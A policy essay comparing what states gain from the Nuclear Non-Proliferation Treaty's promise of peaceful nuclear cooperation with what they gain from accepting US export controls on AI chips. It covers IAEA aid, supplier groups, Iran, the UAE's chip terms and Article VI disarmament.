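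Little of this involves power stations. The EU (2026) told the Agency's board that health and nutrition, food and agriculture, and safety and security received the most money in 2025. A typical project might equip a radiotherapy ward, trace the source of groundwater from the isotopes in it, or suppress an insect pest by releasing males sterilised with radiation. The G-77 and China (2026), the group through which developing countries speak in UN bodies, praised a laboratory in the Galápagos that measures microplastics and a prototype house in the Philippines made with recycled plastic treated with radiation. Malaysia has a pilot plant in the same plastics scheme. For countries that want nuclear power, the Agency mostly offers planning advice, training and reviews of their preparations.

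The IAEA's technical cooperation programme is modest in size. The Agency expects €129.1 million for it in 2026, or 17 percent of its total resources of €759 million, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). About €92 million of that is core project funding, €35 million comes from extra donations and €2 million from recipients. The forecast for 2027 is €128.1 million. In 2024 the programme supported 151 countries and territories, 36 of them among the least developed, according to the IAEA. Its resources that year were €135.4 million, according to the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025), an average of just under €900,000 per recipient. Before adjusting for inflation, total resources had grown by about 70 percent since 2015, when they were €78.9 million.

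Most of the money comes from the Technical Cooperation Fund, to which members contribute voluntarily. Inspections, by contrast, are funded through the Agency's regular budget, which members are obliged to pay, and take up 39 percent of its operational portion. In 2024, 111 states paid their full share of the technical cooperation fund, 16 paid part of it and 50 paid nothing, but the fund still collected 95 percent of its target because the largest contributors paid almost all of their shares. The United States gave €23.7 million and China €13.9 million. In 2025, payments came to 99.6 percent of the €98 million target set in the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Fund Allocation for 2025* (2024).

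Donors have therefore largely kept their specific pledge, but developing countries object to its size. The G-77 and China complained in June 2026 that new money for the programme had fallen in 2025 while the number of recipients kept growing. They want funding that is "sufficient, assured and predictable", and they don't regard extra donations as a substitute. They also protested that equipment was being delayed or refused and that their experts faced visa restrictions.

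### A benefit that non-members share

A state qualifies for the programme by belonging to the IAEA, which has 180 members, so it is hard to describe the programme as a reward for joining the NPT. IAEA's *Strengthening of the Agency's technical cooperation activities* (2023) quotes the purpose in the Agency's founding statute, which is to spread the benefits of atomic energy "throughout the world". The Agency is eleven years older than the treaty, so its statute could hardly have limited those benefits to NPT members.

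India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, but all three belong to the IAEA and paid into its technical cooperation fund in 2024. In March 2025 the IAEA named a cancer institute in India as one of its regional centres for training and support. Although India had refused the treaty and built nuclear weapons, its ambassador delivered a statement on the IAEA's annual report on behalf of the G-77 and China in June 2026. The statement called for more transfer of nuclear technology to developing countries.

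The group also opposes attaching any condition to technical cooperation, and says explicitly that projects should not depend on a country's nuclear security measures. Its members would presumably object just as strongly if the Agency reserved projects for NPT parties. A state could therefore get this help without giving up the right to a bomb, and giving it up did not guarantee more help than the state's diplomats and donors could arrange.

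The treaty may still have increased the help. Developing countries can cite Article IV whenever the board discusses money, and donors can direct their extra contributions to the recipients they prefer. But that makes technical cooperation a custom that the NPT strengthened rather than a reward for membership.

### Reactors and fuel

The larger transfers went from one government to another. Under the Atoms for Peace programme, which President Eisenhower announced in December 1953, the United States shared research reactors, fuel and training with friendly states. The programme began well before the NPT, and Asterisk describes it as an extension of American soft power. Just over 400 power reactors were running in some 30 countries in 2025, according to The New Indian Express' October 2026 report *Nuclear power could more than triple by 2060, UN agency says*, and most of the treaty's members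 have never had a power reactor.

A sale usually begins with a bilateral nuclear cooperation agreement. American ones are known as "123 agreements" after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The agreement sets the terms on which companies may apply for export licences, but it doesn't oblige anyone to sell. A non-nuclear-weapon state normally has to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material, promise not to use the exports in any nuclear explosive, and ask the United States for permission before it reprocesses fuel or passes anything to another country. If the state tests a nuclear device, the United States can demand its goods back.

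The UAE's 2009 agreement went further. The UAE gave up enrichment and reprocessing on its own territory, and a South Korean consortium built four reactors for it at Barakah under a contract worth about $20 billion, more than a hundred times the IAEA's yearly budget for technical cooperation. The project still needed an American agreement because the reactor design used American technology. American control over nuclear trade therefore extends to technology abroad, as the foreign direct product rule does for chips, but the UAE accepted the nuclear controls in a signed agreement.

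In *Atomic Assistance* (2012), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that suppliers mainly used civilian nuclear help to strengthen allies and to court the enemies of their enemies. Treaty membership doesn't explain who received such deals. India was among the early recipients. Canada supplied it with a research reactor in the 1950s, and an American company built two power reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay, in the 1960s.

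### How suppliers narrowed the offer

Article III requires safeguards on exports of "especially designed or prepared" equipment but does not list that equipment. In 1971 several supplier states began meeting under a Swiss official, Claude Zangger, to write a list. The Zangger Committee published it in 1974, and it became known as the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggered a requirement for safeguards. A buyer that accepted inspection could still, in principle, get every item on the list.

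India tested its nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from the Canadian research reactor, which ran with American heavy water. India had promised to use the reactor and the heavy water peacefully, and it described the test as a peaceful explosion. Suppliers concluded that inspecting individual exports wasn't enough and that they should sell some technologies sparingly or not at all. Seven of them began meeting in London and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. One was France, which had not joined the NPT and so had stayed outside the Zangger Committee. The group's guidelines, published in 1978, called for "restraint" in exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology.

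That restraint could affect states that had done everything the treaty required. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975 while it was arranging to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States put pressure on both governments, and South Korea gave up the plant early in 1976. American officials had good reason to be suspicious, because South Korea had been running a secret weapons programme. But the plant would have been under safeguards, and South Korea did not get it despite ratifying the treaty.

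The group tightened its rules again after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors found a hidden weapons programme in Iraq, an NPT party. From 1992 its members would supply nuclear items to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if safeguards covered all of that state's nuclear activities (full-scope safeguards). They also began to control dual-use goods, such as precision machine tools, which also have ordinary industrial uses. In 2011 they agreed on criteria for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. These included that the buyer belong to the NPT and accept the stricter inspections in the IAEA's Additional Protocol, with an allowance for regional arrangements on the inspections.

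### Tarapur

The US Congress had acted before the group did. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 made full-scope safeguards a condition of American nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. After a grace period of about two years, the condition also covered agreements already in force.

In a 1963 agreement, the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for India's Tarapur reactors for thirty years, and India agreed to buy it nowhere else. The agreement applied safeguards only to Tarapur. India refused to open its other facilities to inspection and said that one party couldn't rewrite a contract by passing a law. The United States argued that India had itself changed the circumstances by testing a nuclear device.

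In May 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission unanimously refused to license two fuel shipments to India. President Carter overruled it. Congress could block the shipments only if both chambers voted to do so. The House voted 298 to 98 to block them, but in September the Senate voted 48 to 46 to allow them. The dispute ended in 1982, when the United States and India agreed that France would supply the fuel instead.

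India kept its reactors running without accepting full-scope safeguards, but it learned that an American supply contract lasted only as long as Congress allowed. The United States upheld its new rule but lost the trade to a competitor. It had just as much trouble with its allies, because the Act also called for American consent before partners reprocessed US-origin fuel, and Euratom refused to renegotiate on those terms. Successive presidents exempted Euratom for a year at a time until a new agreement came into force in 1996.

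### The exemption for India

By the 2000s the United States wanted India as a strategic partner. But under the 1992 rule India couldn't buy reactors or uranium from members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group while much of its programme was closed to inspectors. On 6 September 2008 the group waived the rule for India alone, at Washington's urging. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to drop their objections.

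India agreed to separate its civilian and military programmes, put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards, sign an Additional Protocol and continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear testing. It kept its weapons and could use the reactors not under safeguards as it liked.

The 2008 waiver for India was hard to reconcile with a principle NPT parties had adopted in 1995 as part of the settlement that made the treaty permanent. The principle was that new supply arrangements should require full-scope safeguards and a binding commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons. South Africa had dismantled its bombs and joined the treaty in 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state. After 2008 it could fairly ask what civilian benefit it had received that India had been denied. One such benefit was eligibility for enrichment and reprocessing technology, because the 2011 criteria require NPT membership, but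 few suppliers were offering that technology to anyone. The waiver's defenders said, correctly, that it brought more Indian reactors under inspection than isolation had. Still, India got the exemption because it was a large country whose friendship Washington wanted. The UAE won its favourable terms on AI chips through the same sort of bargaining.

### Did civilian help spread weapons?

Suppliers said they withheld technology because it could help buyers build bombs. If they were wrong, the restrictions broke a promise. If they were right, Article IV had a built-in conflict, because the most useful help would also be the most dangerous.

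Fuhrmann tested the claim in a 2009 article in the journal *International Security*, using more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. After taking account of other influences, such as threats from rivals, he found that countries that had received civilian help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to acquire the bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. This was true even of help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, and he concluded that any nuclear assistance can be misused. He argued that civilian help gives a country trained people and equipment, which make a bomb cheaper to build, so leaders who feel insecure are more tempted to pursue one.

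In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow compared technical cooperation under the IAEA's own programme with states' decisions to pursue nuclear weapons. They separated help with the nuclear fuel cycle, such as uranium processing and fuel, from other help, and found that states that received fuel-cycle assistance were more likely to seek weapons. This result is narrower than Fuhrmann's and easier to believe, since other projects, such as breeding sterile flies, don't help a state learn how to produce plutonium.

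Both studies may partly have cause and effect reversed, because a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for civilian help. Statistical controls can only partly correct for this, since governments hide such ambitions. Few countries have ever pursued weapons, so a handful of cases can also change the estimates. Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), argues that the danger from civilian power programmes is overstated. He accepts that they improve a country's technical capacity, but says they also make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and give the country more to lose from sanctions.

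On balance, suppliers had reasonable grounds to restrict help with the fuel cycle, but the evidence gives them much less reason to limit help with radiotherapy machines or water testing. They did restrict fuel-cycle help, and they paid for the other kind at a level the recipients consider too low.

### Are the supplier groups the real counterpart of chip controls?

The nuclear exporters' rules look much more like chip controls than the NPT does. Sellers met without the buyers, decided which countries were trustworthy, restricted dual-use goods as well as specialised ones, and changed the criteria when alarmed. They also made an exception for a country they wanted closer ties with. The 1978 Act is closer still, because a single government wrote it and applied it to deals that other governments had already signed. On this view, it is misleading to compare BIS's rules with the treaty, since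 nuclear exporters also decided what to sell without the buyers' consent.

The argument is sound about the restrictions themselves, but nuclear suppliers could also appeal to the safeguards condition on exports in Article III.2, which every state that ratified the NPT had accepted. When a supplier insisted that Nigeria accept inspection before buying a reactor, it was asking for something Nigeria had already promised. The same condition applied to Nigeria's own exports.

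| Control | Who made it | What buyers had already accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Zangger Committee's trigger list, 1974 | Supplier states that were NPT parties or preparing to join | Safeguards on these exports, under Article III.2 |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group's limits on enrichment and reprocessing | Supplier governments, by consensus | No such limit; Article IV favours exchange |
| US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, 1978 | The US Congress | Existing supply agreements, which the Act set out to change |
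| US chip controls | BIS | Nothing comparable, unless a government has negotiated its own terms |

Article III.2 requires suppliers to demand safeguards, but it doesn't authorise them to withhold enrichment equipment from a treaty member in good standing. To do that, they relied on the general freedom of states to choose what they export, and on Article I, which forbids nuclear powers to help anyone else acquire weapons. This put them in much the same position as BIS, except that they had also promised the "fullest possible exchange". Suppliers also adopted the full-scope rule in 1992 without asking their customers, but the customers endorsed it at the NPT conference three years later.

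Buyers could also change their standing with suppliers. Brazil joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1996, two years before it joined the NPT, and has had a vote on the group's guidelines since. For most items on the trigger list, a government that accepted safeguards met the main condition of supply. A Malaysian chip buyer has no equivalent inspection that would settle whether it can buy, because BIS also weighs the Malaysian government's conduct and American foreign policy.

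The long life of the nuclear supplier groups is weaker evidence than it seems that sellers can run a control regime alone. It shows that buyers will tolerate rules they didn't write when they have already accepted much of the principle behind them. India and Pakistan had not accepted that principle, and both went on building weapons, importing what they could and relying on their own industry for the rest.

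### Iran's enrichment

Iran is the hardest test of Article IV, because it joined the treaty in 1970 and says the treaty protects its right to enrich uranium. It has a respectable case. Article IV mentions "production" and makes no exception for enrichment, and other non-nuclear-weapon states, including Brazil, Japan, Germany and the Netherlands, have enriched uranium under safeguards without anyone accusing them of breaking the treaty. American officials have sometimes answered that Article IV contains no right to enrich at all, which is hard to reconcile with the treatment of those four countries.

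The better argument against Iran is that it had a right to enrich uranium but, through its own conduct, lost the use of that right until it restored confidence. In 2002 an exile group revealed undeclared enrichment work in Iran, and in 2005 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. From 2006 the UN Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, which it was legally bound to do as a UN member.

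The 2015 nuclear deal left open whether the treaty gives its members a right to enrich uranium. Iran agreed to enrich to no more than 3.67 percent, enough for power reactors, for fifteen years, and the Security Council lifted its order to suspend enrichment. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran later enriched some uranium to 60 percent, a short technical step from the roughly 90 percent used in weapons.

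On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. Britain, France and Germany restored the Security Council's earlier measures that September, though Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. Rafael Grossi (2025), the head of the IAEA, told the board that by November inspectors had returned to many of the sites the attacks had spared.

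The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and the Agency withdrew its inspectors. Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* reported that Grossi told the Agency's general conference in September that inspectors had made only one on-site check in Iran in more than six months, a June visit to the Bushehr power plant. He also said that more than a year had passed since the Agency lost track of Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium. The dispute also deadlocked the NPT's review conference that May, according to *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026).

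The bombing may have destroyed equipment, but it also removed the inspectors, whose access states accept in exchange for civilian nuclear help. Other governments might conclude that enrichment invites attack and isn't worth having, or that declaring their plants to inspectors gives them no protection. But Iran has a record of concealment, so its case is a poor guide to how others would treat a state that had obeyed the rules.

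Talks had made little progress by late November. Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would get rid of its enriched uranium and never resume enrichment, according to a source cited in Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said a fair formula on enrichment was possible within a wider agreement, but he refused to send the stockpile abroad. Iran's security chief also refused, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. A few days earlier, a foreign ministry spokesman had been less flexible than Araghchi, telling reporters that Iran would not suspend or reduce enrichment to get a deal, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026).

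The NPT does not require any member to give up enrichment permanently, so the United States has to seek a separate promise from Iran. The UAE made that promise in 2009 and received four reactors, but the conflict in the region has since affected the Barakah plant that houses them. Grossi reported to the board of the IAEA (2026) in June that a drone had damaged an electrical installation there on 17 May 2026, and that the plant had to use diesel generators.

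## What do states get in return for accepting US chip controls?

States do get something in return for accepting chip controls. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), which gave up uranium enrichment and got four reactors, has also benefited unusually well from chip controls. Since July 2026, its government agencies have been able to buy the best AI chips without a licence. Washington has offered other governments larger quotas, help with finance and membership of a technology coalition. American cloud companies also rent computing power to customers in most of the world.

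These offers may still be worth less than what the NPT gave. Every party to the treaty has Article IV's right to peaceful nuclear energy on published terms, and international law obliges the other parties to respect it. The right has outlasted many changes of government in the supplier states. In return, non-nuclear-weapon states exercise restraint that inspectors verify, whereas a seller might ask for money or political alignment. The practical help Article IV promises is less secure, since the treaty sets no amount and suppliers kept narrowing what they would sell.

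### Quotas and approved buyers

A middle-tier government would have had to align its export controls with American ones to get the Diffusion Rule's doubled chip quota. BIS would have decided which governments qualified, and it dropped the offer with the rest of the rule in May 2025.

A data-centre operator could itself seek "validated end user" status, which let it receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes how the Diffusion Rule split this status into universal and national types. Universal status suited companies building in many countries and limited where they could put their computing power. National status let a company build in one country, up to a ceiling for that country. Both came with security conditions.

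Approved status was the chip offer most like nuclear safeguards. A Brazilian company could have earned it largely through its own conduct, and would then have known what to expect. But according to Holland & Knight, the November 2026 rule abolished the status for data centres, so a Brazilian-owned operator now depends on licences.

### A draft that put a price on the largest orders

In February 2026 the Commerce Department sent other departments a draft replacement for the Diffusion Rule. In *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits*, Eastland (2026) reported for Bloomberg that the draft would have required American approval for AI chip exports to any country. Approval would have depended partly on agreements between governments and on how much computing power each user wanted.

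Larger orders would have faced stricter terms. Up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have qualified for quick approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule that would mandate investments*. Buyers of medium-sized clusters would have had to disclose their business activities and let American officials inspect their sites. CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, which draws on a document seen by Reuters, adds that foreign companies wanting up to 100,000 chips would have needed their government to give assurances to the US government. For 200,000 chips or more, Commerce was considering requiring either investment in US data centres or security guarantees, according to CNA, though Tom's Hardware describes the investment as compulsory.

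Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March, about two weeks after it appeared on the government's list of rules under review, so no government had the chance to accept its terms. An American official told reporters that it had never been more than a draft and that the discussions were preliminary. A former official thought the withdrawal reflected disagreement inside the administration.

The inspections would have made the draft somewhat like a safeguards agreement, except that the inspectors would have worked for the seller's government. The largest buyers might have had to invest as well as pass inspections. The department had a precedent in its chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the UAE, both of which had agreed to invest in the United States. It said on 5 March that officials were discussing how to formalise the approach behind those deals.

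### The Gulf agreements and the case of the UAE

The licences that allowed Nvidia and Cerebras, another American chip company, to supply the two Gulf states reportedly required buyers to match every dollar they spent on AI infrastructure at home with a dollar spent on it in America. Such a condition doubles the capital a buyer needs, which a Gulf sovereign wealth fund can find much more easily than a company in Indonesia can. Tom's Hardware says it would in effect double a buyer's costs, but this is an overstatement because the buyer would own an American asset at the end.

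Buyers in the UAE had needed licences for advanced chips since 2023. In May 2025 their government and the United States agreed on a framework for AI cooperation. In January 2026 the UAE became the ninth signatory of Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on technology supply chains, according to Computer Weekly's *UAE signs Pax Silica declaration to advance AI-era security*. Six months later BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, whose members get the most generous US licence exceptions.

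Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry, can receive advanced chips without a licence, but state-owned companies cannot. Eight American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, can also receive them without a licence in the UAE, as can two Emirati AI companies, G42 and Core42. Any other company can ask BIS for approval, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide. The rule also gives the government and approved companies easier access to some military goods, satellites and equipment for desalination and civil nuclear power.

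BIS's stated reasons are the UAE's help against Iran, including during the American military campaign of 2026, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. BIS also credits the UAE with effective export controls and mentions that a BIS officer stationed there works with the authorities to prevent diversion.

The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) cautions against press reports that called all these goods licence-free for the UAE. The rule mainly widens licence exceptions, and approved buyers must still obey restrictions on end uses and end users.

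US regulations set out how companies in the UAE can apply for approval. The procedure covers only that country, so a company in Malaysia cannot use it, however good its security. The regulation also does not oblige the United States to keep offering the UAE these terms. BIS issued the rule without a comment period and could amend it the same way, so a future administration could withdraw the privileges without asking Congress or the Emirati government.

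The Emirati companies G42 and Core42 have even less certainty. Their approval expires on 6 April 2027, less than nine months after it began, unless BIS decides otherwise. Under the rule, they are expected to apply again by that date or become American companies, which would secure their access to chips.

Part of what the UAE gives in return is a form of verified restraint, since it polices the chip trade with an American official on site. But BIS gives at least as much weight to investment and military support, and a poor, neutral country could offer neither of these even if its customs officers were equally careful.

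The UAE's 2009 nuclear agreement required a more definite commitment, that the UAE give up enrichment and reprocessing. In return, the United States promised it terms no less favourable than those of any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. If Washington let Saudi Arabia enrich uranium, the UAE could ask to reopen its agreement. The chip rule contains no similar protection if Saudi Arabia gets better terms.

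### American packages for export

Few countries can match Emirati investment, but the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, is meant for a wider market. The Commerce Department selects groups of companies that can supply a complete AI system, including chips, data centres, models, security and applications. American officials then promote these systems abroad.

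The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires an American company to lead each group and sets 51 percent as the normal minimum US share of the hardware's value. The agency's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reports that companies submitted 78 applications by the deadline. Commerce named the first 33 groups on 16 November, the day BIS put its new chip rule on public display. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reports that the programme now has "SI", for super intelligence, in its name and that from 30 November companies could apply for help with single deals without offering a complete system.

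The programme's benefits go to the sellers. A selected group may get introductions to foreign governments, faster review of its export licences and referrals to federal lenders. According to the call for proposals, selection doesn't guarantee a licence, finance or any particular form of diplomatic support. If Indonesia's tax authority chose one of the packages, BIS might consider the licence application sooner, but it could still refuse without breaking any promise to Indonesia. A buyer in Poland needs no licence, so it would gain mainly from any financing.

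In exceptional cases, a foreign company may be the main supplier of hardware, or supply the models, in a package for its own country if the Commerce Department decides that this serves the US national interest. Under this provision, a French developer could supply the models in a package for France but not for Morocco.

Commerce also prefers proposals for markets where American engagement could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and that of a "country of concern". It therefore has more reason to favor a government considering Huawei than one already committed to American suppliers. Article IV, by contrast, promises help especially to non-nuclear-weapon states that have joined the treaty.

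The US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) says that American leadership in AI depends on being able to export it to allies. This self-interest does not make the offer worthless, since supporters of Atoms for Peace also expected reactor exports to win influence. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the administration must use the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. This criticism is more damaging, because buyers gain little from the programme if it approves only such deals. The first selections are too recent to show whether this will happen.

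### What membership of Pax Silica brings

The United States launched Pax Silica in 2025 to secure supplies of the minerals, energy, chips and other goods that AI requires. By June 2026 it had about twenty other members, including the European Union, India, Japan and Singapore, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads it, announced Pax Pass, a scheme to speed members' AI-related cargo through Panama. He also presented a declaration on AI opportunity with 35 signatories, and said governments should not approach AI mainly through restriction.

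ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026) described Pax Silica that month as resting so far on declarations of principle. The United States and nine partners signed another, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. The signatories recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" and plan working groups on subjects such as supply chains and security. They also reaffirm that they will cooperate in enforcing their policies to protect sensitive technology. Members are thus expected to help with controls as well as benefit from trade.

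Singapore was one of the nine, and the next day BIS released the text of the rule that made it a licensed state. The rule treated Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil the same way, none of which were on The National's list of members in June. Israel also signed the declaration, but Holland & Knight point out that most Israeli designers of advanced chips will face immediate disruption under the November rule. Foundries now need a licence to transfer certain chips unless the designer has approved or authorised status, and a designer based in Israel cannot qualify as authorised. Qatar, another signatory, remains a licensed state. Membership may help a government in later negotiations, but it has not protected any member from the controls.

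### Renting from American companies

Many users do not need to own chips. A Malaysian hospital can rent H100s by the hour from an American-owned data centre in Johor, or pay to use an American AI model that runs there, without asking BIS for permission. The November rule's exemption for American-owned recipients, described in Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), helps keep this option open.

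Renting is the most widely available of the offers and the quickest to use. It is also easy to take away, because the provider can end the service as its contract allows and BIS can change the exemption. A customer who loses the service has no chips and, in most cases, no copy of the model. By contrast, when American fuel for India's reactors at Tarapur stopped, India kept the reactors and found another supplier.

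The exemption also pushes customers towards American providers, since their Malaysian-owned competitors need licences. Any data centre has to watch its customers closely, because the November rule's limit on computing power for Chinese companies also covers non-Chinese customers that train models for them, according to Holland & Knight. A Singaporean software company could use up part of a data centre's allowance by training a model for a client in Shanghai.

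### H200s for China

China has not accepted the controls, but the United States has made it an offer too. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent. On 15 January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with faster memory than the H100 but the same TPP of 15,832. Nvidia's B300 exceeds the TPP limit, at about 54,000.

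Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. The sales must not delay American orders or take foundry capacity away from American customers. The Chinese buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users from China and seven other countries. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter has declared.

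Chips made in Taiwan enter the United States for testing before they go to China, which lets the US government collect its 25 percent charge. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so a presidential proclamation of 14 January imposed the charge as an import tariff.

Chinese and Malaysian buyers both need a licence, and BIS reviews applications from both case by case. The objection that China, a denied state, can now buy what a licensed state must request is therefore not literally true. Malaysian companies can also apply for the B300, which is more than three times as powerful as the H200, and they needed no licence for either chip until November.

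The objection is stronger for the H200 alone. BIS restricts sales to Malaysia because chips sent there might end up in China, yet it is willing to license the H200 for China directly. BIS could answer that selling a capped number of tested chips to a known buyer is safer than having chips smuggled. That is a good reason to control B300s in Malaysia but a weaker reason to control H200s there. The January rule also kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China, so a company in Shenzhen could have a better chance of getting H200s than its own subsidiary in Johor.

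The Malaysian government can reasonably resent that BIS considers its conduct when reviewing applications from Malaysia, while the conditions for H200 sales to China include no comparable test of the Chinese government. Those conditions are mostly about protecting American supply, raising money and limiting what the buyer can do with the chips.

### How the offers compare with a treaty right

| Offer | Open to all on published terms? | Legally owed to the state? | Durable across governments? | What does the recipient give? |
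|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful nuclear energy (NPT) | Yes, to every party | The right is; a particular sale is not | The right has lasted since 1970; supply has been less reliable | Renunciation of nuclear weapons, under inspection |
| Diffusion Rule's larger quotas | Middle-tier countries only | No | BIS dropped them after four months | Export controls aligned with American ones |
| Chip terms for the UAE | Published, but for one country | No | BIS can amend them; two approvals expire in April 2027 | Investment, military support and policing of diversion |
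| American AI Exports Program | Published for sellers; no entitlement for buyers | No | Rests on an executive order | Payment, and a choice of American technology |
| Pax Silica | Members only | No | Too new to judge | Political alignment and help with enforcement |
| American cloud services | Widely, on commercial terms | No; customers have contracts | Depends on the provider and on BIS | Rental fees |
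| H200 sales to China | Published, for buyers in China and Macau | No | BIS can reverse the policy | Money, customer checks and a cap on volume |

The chip offers differ in how open they are and what they require in return, but no government can claim any of them as a right. The offers have also changed quickly. A government that spent early 2025 preparing to qualify for the Diffusion Rule's larger quota would gain nothing from that work under the present rules.

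The chip controls are also less clear than the treaty about what a state must do to receive benefits. Malaysia could tighten its customs checks next year without knowing whether BIS would consider them sufficient, or whether investing in Texas would have helped more.

### Does trade deliver more than nuclear aid did?

Defenders of the American approach can reply that governments want working technology more than rights. The UAE went from a framework agreement to licence-free chips for its government in 14 months, and rented computing power can be available the same day. By contrast, the UAE ordered its nuclear plant in 2009, and the first reactor entered commercial operation in 2021.

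The chip trade also involves larger sums than nuclear aid. The IAEA's technical cooperation programme had less than €900,000 per recipient in 2024. A thousand H100s, a small order for a cloud company, would cost $30 million at around $30,000 each, or roughly thirty years of that aid. Nvidia also earns money on every chip it exports, which gives it a motive to supply other countries that aid donors lack. About 150 countries can import advanced chips without a licence, whereas the NPT requires even Switzerland and New Zealand to accept nuclear inspections.

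This is a strong case for countries that can pay. But countries have to buy the thousand chips, while the IAEA gives most of its help for free, and the 36 least developed countries in its programme would struggle to replace that help with purchases. Chip sales are more fairly compared with reactor sales, which also ran to billions of dollars and went mostly to countries with money or strategic importance. Chips arrive faster mainly because a data centre is easier to build than a nuclear power station.

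Much of this trade would happen without controls. Malaysia could import chips freely until November 2026, so a licence granted now only restores part of what it had. Similarly, the first paragraph of Article IV protects a freedom that states already had. The new benefits on the chip side are export finance, priority in the licence queue and the UAE's wider privileges, which Washington grants at its discretion.

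Speed also matters less over the life of a data centre, because the owner has to replace the chips every few years to keep up, and each new generation may need a new permission. G42's current approval will expire long before the chips bought under it wear out.

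## Did the states that kept the technology promise to limit themselves?

The NPT also contains a promise about the nuclear powers' own weapons. Article VI commits every party to pursue negotiations in good faith on measures to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on "general and complete disarmament", which would cover conventional forces too. The article began as a line in the preamble, but non-nuclear states pressed for more. Although it applies to every party, only five have nuclear weapons to negotiate away.

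The wording is cautious. An analysis from the Arms Control Association, an American research group, points out that "pursue negotiations", "effective measures" and "at an early date" all qualify the commitment, and that the drafters could have required agreements by a fixed date. A paper from Chatham House, the London policy institute, suggests that they set no deadline because governments valued the ban on new nuclear powers for their own security and would not make it conditional on particular disarmament steps. If they had, a stalled negotiation between Washington and Moscow could have released their neighbours from the promise not to build a bomb.

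### A duty to negotiate or a duty to disarm

The Carnegie Endowment (2011) summarised a debate between two lawyers over whether the nuclear powers have broken Article VI. Daniel Joyner argued that they have, because the treaties they negotiated only managed their arsenals, which is arms control rather than disarmament. Christopher Ford, who later ran counterproliferation policy in the Trump White House, replied that they have not, because the article calls for negotiations in good faith but requires no specific step.

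The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, had already interpreted the article more strictly in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion that the General Assembly had requested. All fourteen judges agreed that states must both pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith and conclude them. The Court described this as an obligation to achieve a precise result.

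Critics of that passage make three reasonable points. The Assembly had asked only whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons, so the judges went beyond the question. Advisory opinions do not bind states. And no government can conclude a negotiation by itself. If the United States offered fair terms and Russia refused them, it would be odd to say that the United States had broken its promise.

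In its 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice said that threatening or using nuclear weapons is generally illegal. It did not outlaw possessing them, and it could not decide whether a state could lawfully threaten or use them to defend its survival. Campaigners sometimes overstate the opinion. Reaching Critical Will's *International Court of Justice and its 1996 advisory opinion* presents it as a ruling that the weapons themselves are generally illegal.

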